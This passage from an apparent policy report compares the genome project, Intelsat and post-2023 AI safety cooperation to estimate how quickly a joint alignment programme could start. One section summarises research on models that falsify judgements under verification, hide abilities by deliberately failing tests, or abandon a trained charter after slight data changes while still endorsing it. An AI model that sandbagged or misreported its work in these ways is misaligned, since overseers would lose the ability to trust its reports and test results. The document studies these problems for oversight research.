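Speed increased even more. In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could read about 1,000 bases a day. In January 2000 the 20 centres together were reading 1,000 bases a second, or more than 4 million a day for the average centre. Commercial firms built the machines, but the American agencies had helped pay for the development of the method the machines used, so the improvement was partly a result of the plan. It was also partly luck, because the 1990 schedule depended on inventions that nobody had yet made, and the planners could easily have been too optimistic.

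Better machines do not explain the timing of the date changes. In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced a company, Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years for $300 million. Celera would skip the map, break up the whole genome at once and have computers put it back together. Four months later the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003.

Many people in the private sector saw the new date as a response to Celera. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) reports that Collins admitted a "crystallizing effect" but insisted that the public centres would have gone ahead anyway. Richard Gibbs, who ran one of the large centres, said that the project had already been two years ahead of schedule. The dates give their account some support, because planning had begun about a year before Celera's announcement. However, Lambright writes that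 Collins thought the project was falling behind when he took charge in 1993. It may have been behind then and ahead by 1998, but its leaders also had an interest in saying that they had not panicked.

Celera's effect on the draft is much clearer. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed bringing the draft forward by 18 months, to spring 2000. The centres would have to increase sequencing about tenfold in a few months, whereas earlier attempts to do more than double or triple output in a year had nearly always failed. Their directors doubted they could do it but agreed to try. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they feared the genome might become available only to paying subscribers. The target for the complete sequence stayed at 2003. Because of Celera, researchers therefore probably got a public draft more than a year earlier. Celera brought the completion date forward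 by at most the two years gained in 1998, and may have done so by much less.

Celera also allows a rough comparison between one company and an international consortium. Its staff read 14.8 billion bases of overlapping fragments in nine months and finished a first assembly on 23 June 2000, just over two years after Venter's announcement. Celera began after eight years of publicly funded work on methods, and *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) explains that its scientists combined their own data with the public project's. The public project could not use Celera's private database in the same way. The comparison shows that a single organisation could move very fast once the technology and shared data existed, but not that sharing the work among countries was unnecessary, or how long a company would have needed if it had started in 1990.

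The project may also have finished early because a few centres did most of the work. During a three-year pilot phase, eight teams tested methods for large-scale sequencing. In March 1999 NHGRI gave $81.6 million to three American centres, chosen by peer review from the pilot projects that had each finished at least 15 million bases, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. Together with the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute and Wellcome's Sanger Centre, they formed the G5, whose members held weekly calls, shared protocols and took turns presenting technical advances. Lambright credits them with 85 per cent of the sequencing.

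The funders gave more work to the most productive centres, which was the opposite of fair return. This also made the project much less international during its fastest period. Birney says Celera's arrival narrowed the main partners to four American laboratories and one British one. German and Japanese researchers still did important work on chromosome 21, as French researchers did on chromosome 14. But the five large centres would have needed to produce only about 18 per cent more to complete the sequence alone. The project is therefore good evidence that two countries can work quickly by cooperating closely, with others taking part, but weaker evidence that six equal partners could have worked as quickly.

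The effect of coordination is harder to assess, because there was no similar project without the Bermuda rules. Collins and colleagues argue that direct contact between scientists worked better than an arrangement among heads of state and health ministers would have. That is plausible, given how long ITER's members took to agree. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) attributes the faster draft to pooled expertise as well as more money. Wellcome alone released £48 million for 12 months of work, so the effects of expertise and money are impossible to separate.

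The order of events suggests that the acceleration had several causes. The centres had common standards and daily release by 1997, two years before sequencing accelerated, so these rules alone cannot have caused it. But without them, the funders would have found it much harder to shift work to the best centres and combine the results. Cheaper sequencing was essential. Competition made the leaders use it sooner, and concentrating work at the best centres helped them do so within months.

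### What "complete" meant

The sequence finished in 2003 covered 99 per cent of the gene-containing parts of the genome, against a target of 95 per cent, and had at most one error in 10,000 bases. Fewer than 400 gaps remained, compared with about 150,000 in the draft. Bruce Alberts, who had chaired the 1988 committee, said its members had not been sure that the project could achieve even an error rate ten times as high.

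However, about 8 per cent of the whole genome was missing. Much of it lay in highly repetitive regions such as the centromeres, the narrow parts of chromosomes. Researchers could not assemble these regions with the methods of the time because the fragments were too similar to put in order. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* reports that some advisers worried in 1998 that, without a precise definition of "complete", the leaders could simply declare the sequence complete when the date came. The planners responded by defining a complete sequence as one covering all the DNA that laboratories could reliably copy and sequence with existing technology, which excluded the regions that were too difficult.

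A new group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, started work on the missing regions in 2019. Its scientists used machines that could read 20,000 bases or more at a time, and sometimes more than a million, according to *Beyond the Human Genome Project*. In 2022 they published *The complete sequence of a human genome*, which left out the Y chromosome but had no gaps in the others. They predicted 1,956 genes in the newly added DNA, 99 of which probably code for proteins.

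If the project had promised in 1990 to read every base, it would have missed its deadline by about 17 years. That would be a harsh standard, because the planners put in writing five years before they finished that some regions would be left out, and those regions contained few of the genes that most researchers wanted. But in 1997 the participants in Bermuda had named a sequence with no gaps as their long-term goal, so the project met its deadline partly by leaving the hardest work to others.

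The definition of the draft was even looser. In March 1999 the target was 90 per cent of the human genome. By September it was 90 per cent of the gene-rich part, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Will Be Defined by Spring* (1999). The announcement in June 2000 came four months after the Sanger Centre's most ambitious date, and followed a truce that let the project and Celera claim success together. Phil Green, a geneticist at the University of Washington, told Travis that the point they had chosen was "wholly arbitrary".

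The project did finish early, and these facts help explain why. Managers could count finished bases each week and notice a delay long before a deadline. They could publish a draft while the slower work of closing gaps continued, and other researchers could use even a small part of the sequence. When some regions proved too hard to sequence, managers could leave them out without making the rest useless. ITER's managers can also postpone some systems, but a fusion reactor needs its whole vacuum vessel to work. An alignment programme would have the same freedom as the genome project only if its research could be split into parts that people can check separately.

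### The Human Genome Project's four intervals

No government signed a treaty to start the project, so the closest thing to an agreement is the joint plan that the two American agencies published in April 1990. Other countries joined without renegotiating it, China as late as 1999. The remaining intervals depend on whether the main work includes the years spent on maps and methods or only the full-scale sequencing that began in March 1999.

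| Interval | Main work starts with the 1990 plan | Main work starts with full-scale sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | 1985 to April 1990: about 5 years | the same |
| Set-up time | April to October 1990: 6 months | April 1990 to March 1999: 8 years 11 months |
| Time to first result | October 1990 to the genetic map, September 1994: 3 years 11 months | March 1999 to the draft, June 2000: 1 year 3 months |
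| Time to goal | October 1990 to April 2003: 12 years 6 months | March 1999 to April 2003: 4 years 1 month |

The first column is the better measure of punctuality, because the original 15-year promise covered the whole project. By that measure, the centres took about a sixth less time than planned. The second column shows how quickly they worked once the methods were ready. Its time to first result is a conservative figure, since the centres were already publishing new sequence every day.

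## Intelsat, which began work under an interim agreement

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Its members invested in the system, paid to use it, earned a return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their use. Intelsat was a commercial service, so it is a poor guide to how long research takes, but it is a useful precedent for starting quickly. The founders signed a temporary agreement in August 1964, and their first satellite was in orbit less than eight months later.

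### From an American law to global coverage

In May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight, John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, gives two reasons for the satellite commitment. The United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, so it could expect a quick victory there. It also wanted to reach developing countries, which AT&T, a telephone company planning its own satellite network, had little commercial reason to serve.

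The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for a private company, COMSAT, to build a communications satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications companies bought half of its shares and the public bought the rest, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The interim agreements of August 1964 created Intelsat. Their text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), includes three target dates, and a chronology by COMSAT (1978) gives the actual dates.

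| Milestone | Target in 1964 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite in orbit | 1965 | 6 April 1965 |
| Global coverage | late 1967 | 1 July 1969 |
| Permanent agreements in force | 1 January 1970 | 12 February 1973 |

The first satellite, Early Bird, could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel across the Atlantic. Global coverage was due in 1967 but came at least 18 months late. COMSAT did not order the satellites for it until June 1966 and planned the first launch for 1968, so it would have missed the target even without a launch failure. In September 1968 the rocket carrying the first of these satellites veered off course, and a safety officer destroyed it. Operators completed the coverage by moving a satellite from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean, less than three weeks before the moon landing.

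### How work began before the hard questions were settled

American officials had not discussed the plan with any other country before the 1962 act. They then kept the negotiations small, avoiding the United Nations because they feared Soviet delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. The European governments spent 1963 agreeing on a common position. They considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* records that American officials showed their draft in London, Paris, Bonn and Rome before the first joint conference. That conference met in Rome in February 1964, and the negotiators finished in Washington in July.

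They finished quickly partly because they left the most difficult questions for later: whether Intelsat should have its own international staff, whether it needed an assembly of all members, and who should manage it permanently. A committee of members would report on these questions by January 1969, and the United States would then call a conference. The interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them, so a deadlock could not interrupt the service.

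Several other arrangements saved time:

- The agreement took effect once two governments had signed it without reservation, which happened on the first day. Others could apply it provisionally while they waited for approval at home. Several governments gave their approval only in May 1965, when Early Bird was already in orbit.
- COMSAT had ordered Early Bird from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, four months before there was an agreement. The members accepted the existing contract and paid their shares of what COMSAT had already spent.
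- COMSAT had enough money to start alone. Its share sale in June 1964 raised about $196 million, and the members expected all the satellites and their control equipment to cost $200 million during the interim period.

### One company as manager

COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose the contractors, signed the contracts and operated the system. The members' committee set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work among members in proportion to their investment only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery date. This weak form of fair return let COMSAT use the most capable supplier.

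The committee weighted its votes by expected use, which negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The agreement gave the United States 61 per cent (Hadshar and MacAskill give 60.1), Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. New members could take at most 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61), so no decision could pass without American support.

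For fourteen kinds of important decision, however, the United States needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European votes. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days on certain urgent matters, including the choice of satellite for global coverage, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. The three non-European partners could then supply all the votes the Americans needed. The Europeans could therefore delay the system by two months but not stop it. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

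### The price of starting early

COMSAT was Intelsat's manager, its largest owner and the American representative, and other members came to resent this. American firms also won most of the work. By 1972 the United States was providing 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital but receiving 92 per cent of its spending.

The interim agreement was only partly to blame. According to a history published by ESA, the European Space Agency, Europe started in satellite communications much later than the United States, so American firms would probably have won most of the early contracts under any rules. But the United States also used its lead to discourage competitors. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, and under a policy in the *National Security Action Memoranda*, the United States would help other countries launch communications satellites only for purposes consistent with the single global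 system.

These grievances surfaced when the permanent negotiations opened in February 1969. One dispute was over separate regional systems, which the interim terms banned. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, the United States wanted to keep the ban. A colleague of Leonard Marks, who led the American delegation, told the COMSAT History Project that Marks had thought one conference would be enough. It took three, with two rounds of committee work between them. Intelsat had 68 members by then, far more than had negotiated the interim terms. A compromise from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970. The members agreed on a text in May 1971 and began signing it that August. It could not take effect until 54 governments had accepted it, and the 54th did so in December 1972.

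The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system. They transferred management to Intelsat's own organisation, with COMSAT providing services until 1979, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional systems. The negotiations were slow, but they did not delay the system's growth. While they continued, COMSAT introduced satellites that could each carry about 4,000 telephone circuits, and coverage became global.

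The Soviet Union never joined the early system. In November 1971 it founded Intersputnik with Cuba and seven European and Asian allies. Hadshar and MacAskill doubt that the Soviet Union ever had much reason to join Intelsat, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. Intersputnik remained small, so Intelsat lost little business to the split. But Intelsat achieved its speed without its leader's main rival. The two sides could still use the same equipment when it suited them, and from 1974 the hot line between Moscow and Washington ran through an Intelsat satellite.

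### Intelsat as a model for building AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill present Intelsat as evidence that governments can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. They also argue that the United States and its allies both did better than they would have if the United States had acted alone. The Americans gained prestige and foreign cooperation on ground stations and radio frequencies, while their allies gained access to the technology and some influence over its use. For an AGI project that has to start quickly, they suggest negotiating with a few allies and signing an interim agreement first. They don't claim that such a project is desirable, or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN.

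They also think that letting AT&T build its network would probably have been the fastest way to get an international service, though it would have left out much of the world. So although Intelsat was fast for an intergovernmental body, it was probably slower than AT&T would have been.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by MacAskill alone, bases a draft treaty on the precedent. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. China could join later.

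The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and cooperative non-members 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could not vote. The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the founders would hold 67 per cent of the equity, just enough for a two-thirds majority even if every share carried a vote.

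These terms would also be interim, with permanent ones to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Postponing permanent terms would be much riskier here than it was for Intelsat, whose members could replace an unsuitable satellite after a few years. MacAskill's interim rules would cover the period in which AGI arrives, and some decisions made then might be impossible to reverse. MacAskill calls the paper work in progress and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. He tentatively prefers this design to the feasible alternatives, partly because a project without close competitors could pause if a safety problem arose.

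### The case for using companies instead

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) argues that a new treaty organisation capable of governing AGI might take years or decades to develop, which would be too long if AGI is near. He proposes that one or more ordinary corporations develop AGI under rules set by the host government and sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments could buy shares, vote and receive profits. He thinks this arrangement could begin immediately because company law and stock markets already exist. It would also need less public money than a treaty organisation and suit the existing AI companies better.

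Intelsat is partly evidence against Bostrom's view, since its members reached an agreement two years after the American act. But it also supports his view, because much of its early speed came from COMSAT, a corporation that had raised private money and ordered a satellite before the governments signed anything. Bostrom allows for a similar sequence, in which a company starts work and a treaty later strengthens its position.

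His proposal depends on investors trusting the host government not to seize a company that has become extremely valuable or vital to national security. To guard against seizure, he suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and remote shutdown switches, but negotiating some of these would take some of the time saved. He also concedes that an Intelsat-like body might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might prefer it because their profits would be less exposed to American tax.

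A more basic gap in the proposal, for a joint alignment programme, is that buying shares does not oblige anyone to fund safety research or publish the results, although shareholders can vote on how a company behaves. Governments that wanted shared research would still need an agreement on it, though a much smaller one than MacAskill's treaty.

### Intelsat's four intervals

Intelsat's main work was building the satellite system, which began with the order for Early Bird.

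| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | Kennedy's speech, May 1961 | Interim agreements, August 1964 | 3 years 3 months |
| Set-up time | Interim agreements, August 1964 | Order for Early Bird, April 1964 | none, as work began 4 months before the agreements |
| Time to first result | Order for Early Bird, April 1964 | Commercial service, June 1965 | 1 year 2 months |
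| Time to goal | Order for Early Bird, April 1964 | Global coverage, July 1969 | 5 years 2 months |

The time to goal was at least 40 per cent longer than the 1964 target implied. If the members had insisted on permanent terms before starting, and negotiated at the same pace, they would have waited until 1973, almost twelve years after Kennedy's speech. They might have negotiated faster without a working system to rely on, so the interim agreement probably saved somewhat less than the eight and a half years between the interim and permanent agreements.

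Intelsat needed no set-up time almost entirely because of American dominance. COMSAT could order a satellite before the agreement because it had the money, an American manufacturer with a suitable design, and access to American rockets. American dominance also made the agreement quick to reach, since the Europeans had no credible alternative. Hadshar and MacAskill expect allies to have more bargaining power over AGI, because the United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. They acknowledge that this could slow the negotiations.

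The promise to renegotiate worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 and wait for a stronger position. If partners expected the leader in AI to pull further ahead, the same promise would be worth much less to them, and they would have reason to settle the permanent terms before work began.

Temporary terms and provisional membership do not require a dominant partner, as CERN's provisional council had already shown. More equal partners could use both to start early, but they should expect to spend time finding staff, a site and money, which COMSAT already had.

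## International cooperation on AI safety since 2023

Governments began working together on AI safety in November 2023, and their record since then is the most direct evidence of how fast a joint alignment programme could start. They have moved quickly on small projects. An international scientific report appeared six and a half months after they commissioned it, and a fund for alignment research announced 60 grants less than seven months after it opened. But no group of governments has yet agreed to fund and direct a large research programme together. The most ambitious plan for one, in Europe, was more than two years old by December 2026 and had still not led to an institution.

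### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier models. The summit also commissioned a report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what scientists know about the abilities and dangers of advanced AI.

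| Edition | Published | Time since the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 6½ months |
| First full report | January 2025 | 15 months |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 27 months |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second full edition, came out about a year after the first. A yearly report was too slow to keep up with the subject, so Bengio's team had also published two short updates in the autumn of 2025.

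The first edition was quick for reasons that would only partly apply to a research programme. Its writers summarised existing studies and ran no experiments, so they needed no laboratory, computing power or access to unreleased models. About 30 governments named advisers, but Bengio and the writers decided what went in, and the report contained no policy recommendations for governments to argue over. The British government supplied the staff. The report therefore shows that rival countries, including China, can agree on a joint scientific task in days and see a first draft within months, provided that the task costs little and commits them to nothing.

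### The network of safety institutes

After Bletchley, several governments set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to link these institutes. Six months later, the US departments of Commerce and State launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union.

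By the network's launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had completed a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, covering its academic knowledge, its performance in different languages and its tendency to make things up. Llama was a convenient choice because Meta had published its weights and nobody had to negotiate for access. Members ran two more exercises in 2025, on a wider range of languages and on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

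The network coordinated national institutes rather than running a joint programme. Each institute had its own staff and budget and took instructions from its own government, so it could change direction whenever that government did. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower purpose, which is to work out how to test models well.

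*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, argues that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal" as a result. That may be a little harsh, since a shared testing method is useful even to a smaller group, but the network loses much of its value without active American testers because most of the leading developers are American. The paper also points out that when a company refuses to let the British institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill, and a joint alignment programme that relied on such institutes would have the same problem.

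China has never belonged to the network. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), co-led by safety researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, instead recommends a system centred on the United Nations. It also describes China's proposal for a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by founding its own telecommunications organisation, and something similar could happen with AI.

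### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute opened on 30 July 2025, is the closest thing so far to a joint alignment programme. It funds researchers, who stay at their own institutions and receive between £50,000 and £1 million each. They can also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's alignment team.

The project began with just over £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic organisations. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and others joined later, and the total rose to £27 million. The UK government press release announcing the awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

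The original timetable, in UK government's *The Alignment Project*, was very tight:

1. Researchers had six weeks to send in a short proposal, by 10 September 2025.
2. The institute gave itself one week to choose a shortlist.
3. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal, with help from an assigned sponsor.
4. The institute would announce its decisions to applicants between 5 and 19 November.

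Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the end of that window and 205 days after the launch. The announcement came on the last day of an AI summit in India, and ministers may have saved it for the occasion, so some winners may have heard earlier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute also had to review more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of those who applied.

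Even with the delay, this was fast. The institute already had staff, a government grants system and a network of expert reviewers, and the partners did not have to choose a site or divide up contracts. No rule like fair return applied either. The published shortlisting criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and the winners came from only 8 of the 42 countries.

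The sums are modest, with £27 million averaging £450,000 a project. The institute's budget for alignment grants still compares well with earlier funding in the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. But one British programme, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, had £59 million.

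The fund is tiny compared with a large physics project. ITER's central organisation has an income of about €850 million a year, judging by the staff union's letter about its cuts. The whole Alignment Project, at roughly €31 million, equals about two weeks of that income, which excludes the much larger amount that ITER's members spend on parts at home. Theorists and small research teams cost far less than superconducting magnets, so the gap doesn't prove that the fund is too small. But governments have not yet tried to agree on an alignment budget anywhere near ITER's, and agreement may be harder once they do.

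The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute told researchers to expect the same in *Our priority research areas*. In a later notice in *The Alignment Project*, the institute says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. CERN's members, by contrast, plan their spending five years ahead. A researcher with a one-year grant can write a paper, but hiring a team or starting a five-year project would be risky.

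### What the grants have produced

By September 2026, at least three papers had acknowledged support from the Alignment Project. They give some idea of what such a programme can produce in its first months.

The earliest, from July 2026, is about checking work that is too long for a person to read in full. One existing proposal is to have two AI models debate each other in front of a human judge, but this works only if the two are about equally able and one of them is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one untrusted model can be enough under certain conditions. Suppose a model has drafted a long contract, and judging it properly would take 100,000 small human judgements. In one of their protocols:

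1. The model predicts all 100,000 judgements and locks them in with a cryptographic code, so that it cannot change them later.
2. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that the contract passes if those judgements are right.
3. A person makes a small random sample of the judgements and compares the answers with the locked ones.

The method assumes that the task is *robust*, meaning that the verdict would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements were wrong. The person then needs to check about 2/ε of them, which is 200 checks if ε is 1 per cent, however long the contract is. A model that had falsified more than 1 per cent of the judgements would pass all 200 checks with a probability of at most 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent, and repeating the procedure can make this probability as small as needed. If the model had falsified fewer, the verdict would still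 be right.

This is a real advance in theory, but its conditions are demanding. Other researchers have proved that no such method can work for every task, because some verdicts depend on every judgement. The person must also be able to describe the task step by step, even if they lack the time to do it, and the hardest alignment problems involve tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way. Chen and colleagues list both such tasks and practical experiments as future work.

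Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI models that hide their abilities. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested parties will tell the truth. In their simplest setting, the right action is θ, the developer loses (a − θ)² when the AI takes action a, and the AI would prefer θ + b. The developer knows neither the AI's bias, b, nor how much the AI can do. The AI can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot pass a test that requires an ability it lacks.

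The paper finds that the value of testing depends on how a model's capability relates to its bias. If more capable models are less biased, the developer can give wider permissions to models that do well on tests, and can do as well as if it had known everything from the start. If more capable models are more biased, testing achieves nothing, and the best policy is to give every model the same permissions. The paper describes itself as preliminary and its setting as oversimplified. Still, experimenters could measure how capability and bias are related, and regulators who plan to rely on tests would want to know the answer.

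The third paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), reports experiments on models with up to 110 billion weights. Some researchers hope to align models through *alignment midtraining*, in which a partly trained model is trained on many documents about how it should behave before it learns specific tasks. The researchers taught one model a charter of fair rules for assigning trading ships, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

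Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples, to test whether the models would learn them from the reading alone. The reading raised compliance with those rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, which is well short of reliable. They caution that AI companies may do this kind of training differently, and that outsiders can't check because the companies publish too little about their methods. Researchers in a joint programme can begin without the companies' help, as these did, but they may spend their time testing a version of the method that nobody uses.

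The first of these papers appeared about five months after the awards, but the research took longer than that. The bibliography of *How to Avoid Debate* lists two sources as accessed on 26 June 2025, more than a month before the fund opened. The grant supported work that was already under way. A new programme could also get early results this way, but it would wait longer for results if it had to train people and open new lines of research.

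### Europe's "CERN for AI"

European leaders have discussed a much larger project. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that had already been campaigning for the idea, responded in early 2025 with a detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*.

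By the plan's estimate, the institution would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, about a thousand times the funding of the Alignment Project. It would do basic research on making AI interpretable and reliable, but also build large models, develop applications and work on hardware. Some researchers would work in house, and programme directors with a lot of freedom would fund others elsewhere, as at the American defence research agency DARPA. Its first members would be EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

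The paper recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of public partnership that EU treaties already allow, so that governments would not have to write and ratify a new treaty as CERN's founders did. This would shorten the legal work, but governments would still have to agree on who pays, and €10 billion or more a year is a lot to ask of finance ministries for an institution with no track record.

The Commission has so far concentrated on computing power. Its AI Factories give companies and academics access to supercomputers, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that spending on computing at each one is capped at €400 million. This would buy around 5,000 of the advanced chips then available, while private firms were building clusters of more than 100,000. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for larger "gigafactories" and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. The Commission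 has also grouped various research grants together as AI for science.

Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They say nothing in its initiatives resembles CERN, and they want a coalition of willing countries to found an institution by treaty. They are not neutral, because their members would be obvious candidates for the money. But they are right about the difference from CERN, since a set of computing centres has no common research goal and governments do not direct its research together. It is less clear that their institution would help with alignment, because they argue mainly from Europe's dependence on American technology.

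If von der Leyen's promise counts as the first serious proposal, 2 years 5 months had passed by December 2026 without an agreement to create a European institution. CERN's founders took 2 years 2 months to sign their first agreement, but they were asking for $250,000 to plan a laboratory rather than tens of billions to run one.

### The calls and declarations of 2026

In 2026 frontier AI companies called for international coordination, or at least for a way to slow down. OpenAI's leaders had already proposed an international oversight body in May 2023. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's plans in *Built for broad benefit* and called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. Semafor reported that Anthropic also favoured an option to "slow or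 temporarily pause" AI research. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. In September Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would press for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop.

These statements are significant because a company that asks for a way to slow development is less likely to oppose one. But they concern coordination between developers, and include no offer of money, staff or model access for a joint research programme. OpenAI plans to have AI systems do much of its alignment research inside the company. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would add to the pressure to continue development. Some campaigners want to go further than the companies and stop frontier development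 by treaty.

Governments followed in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", November). They agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is more specific than the Bletchley declaration of three years earlier, but it has far less support from the countries that matter most, since the American and Chinese governments both signed the earlier text.

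Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight ("UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", Al Jazeera, November 2026). In September 2024 UN members had agreed in principle to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. They then needed another eleven months, nearly as long as Guterres proposed for the global framework, to settle the terms of these two bodies, which can only advise.

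All of this activity can look like steady progress towards a joint programme, but it consists of commitments of very different strength.

| Kind of commitment | Examples | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Call | OpenAI's proposal for an international organisation; Guterres's request for a framework | Nothing |
| Declaration | Bletchley declaration; Paris Call | Keep a public promise, with no penalty for breaking it |
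| Funded research | Alignment Project | Pay the agreed grants and carry out the projects |
| Binding duty | The EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks |

Only the funded research directly produces new knowledge about alignment. The AI Act is binding across 27 countries, but it regulates companies. Neither it nor any international agreement requires governments to fund alignment research or share it.

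### The four intervals so far

The clock for a joint alignment programme starts here with the proposal by Ho and colleagues in July 2023.

| Interval | Safety report | Institutes' network | Alignment Project | Large joint alignment programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | Commissioned at the summit in November 2023; earlier talks not dated | May to November 2024: 6 months | Not known, as the partners negotiated before the launch | 3 years 5 months by December 2026, with no agreement |
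| Set-up time | Not separately dated | None, as testing began before the launch | July 2025 to February 2026: nearly 7 months | Not yet begun |
| Time to first result | November 2023 to May 2024: 6½ months | First joint test ready at the launch | February to July 2026: about 5 months | Not yet begun |
| Time to goal | November 2023 to January 2025: 15 months | No end point set | No end point set | Not yet begun |

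Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia pay for the Alignment Project, and its researchers work in eight countries. A British institute runs it, and the other governments are closer to donors than to directors. One could still argue that it is already a small joint programme and that the last column is therefore too strict. A government satisfied with such an arrangement could join one within months. The much longer wait in the last column applies to governments that want a share of control, a budget in the billions or guaranteed access to frontier models.

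## What made the projects fast or slow

The cases differ enormously in speed, as their four intervals show side by side. ITER's last two figures are forecasts.

| Case | Agreement time | Set-up time | Time to first result | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | 21 years | about 4 years | about 24 years | at least 29 years |
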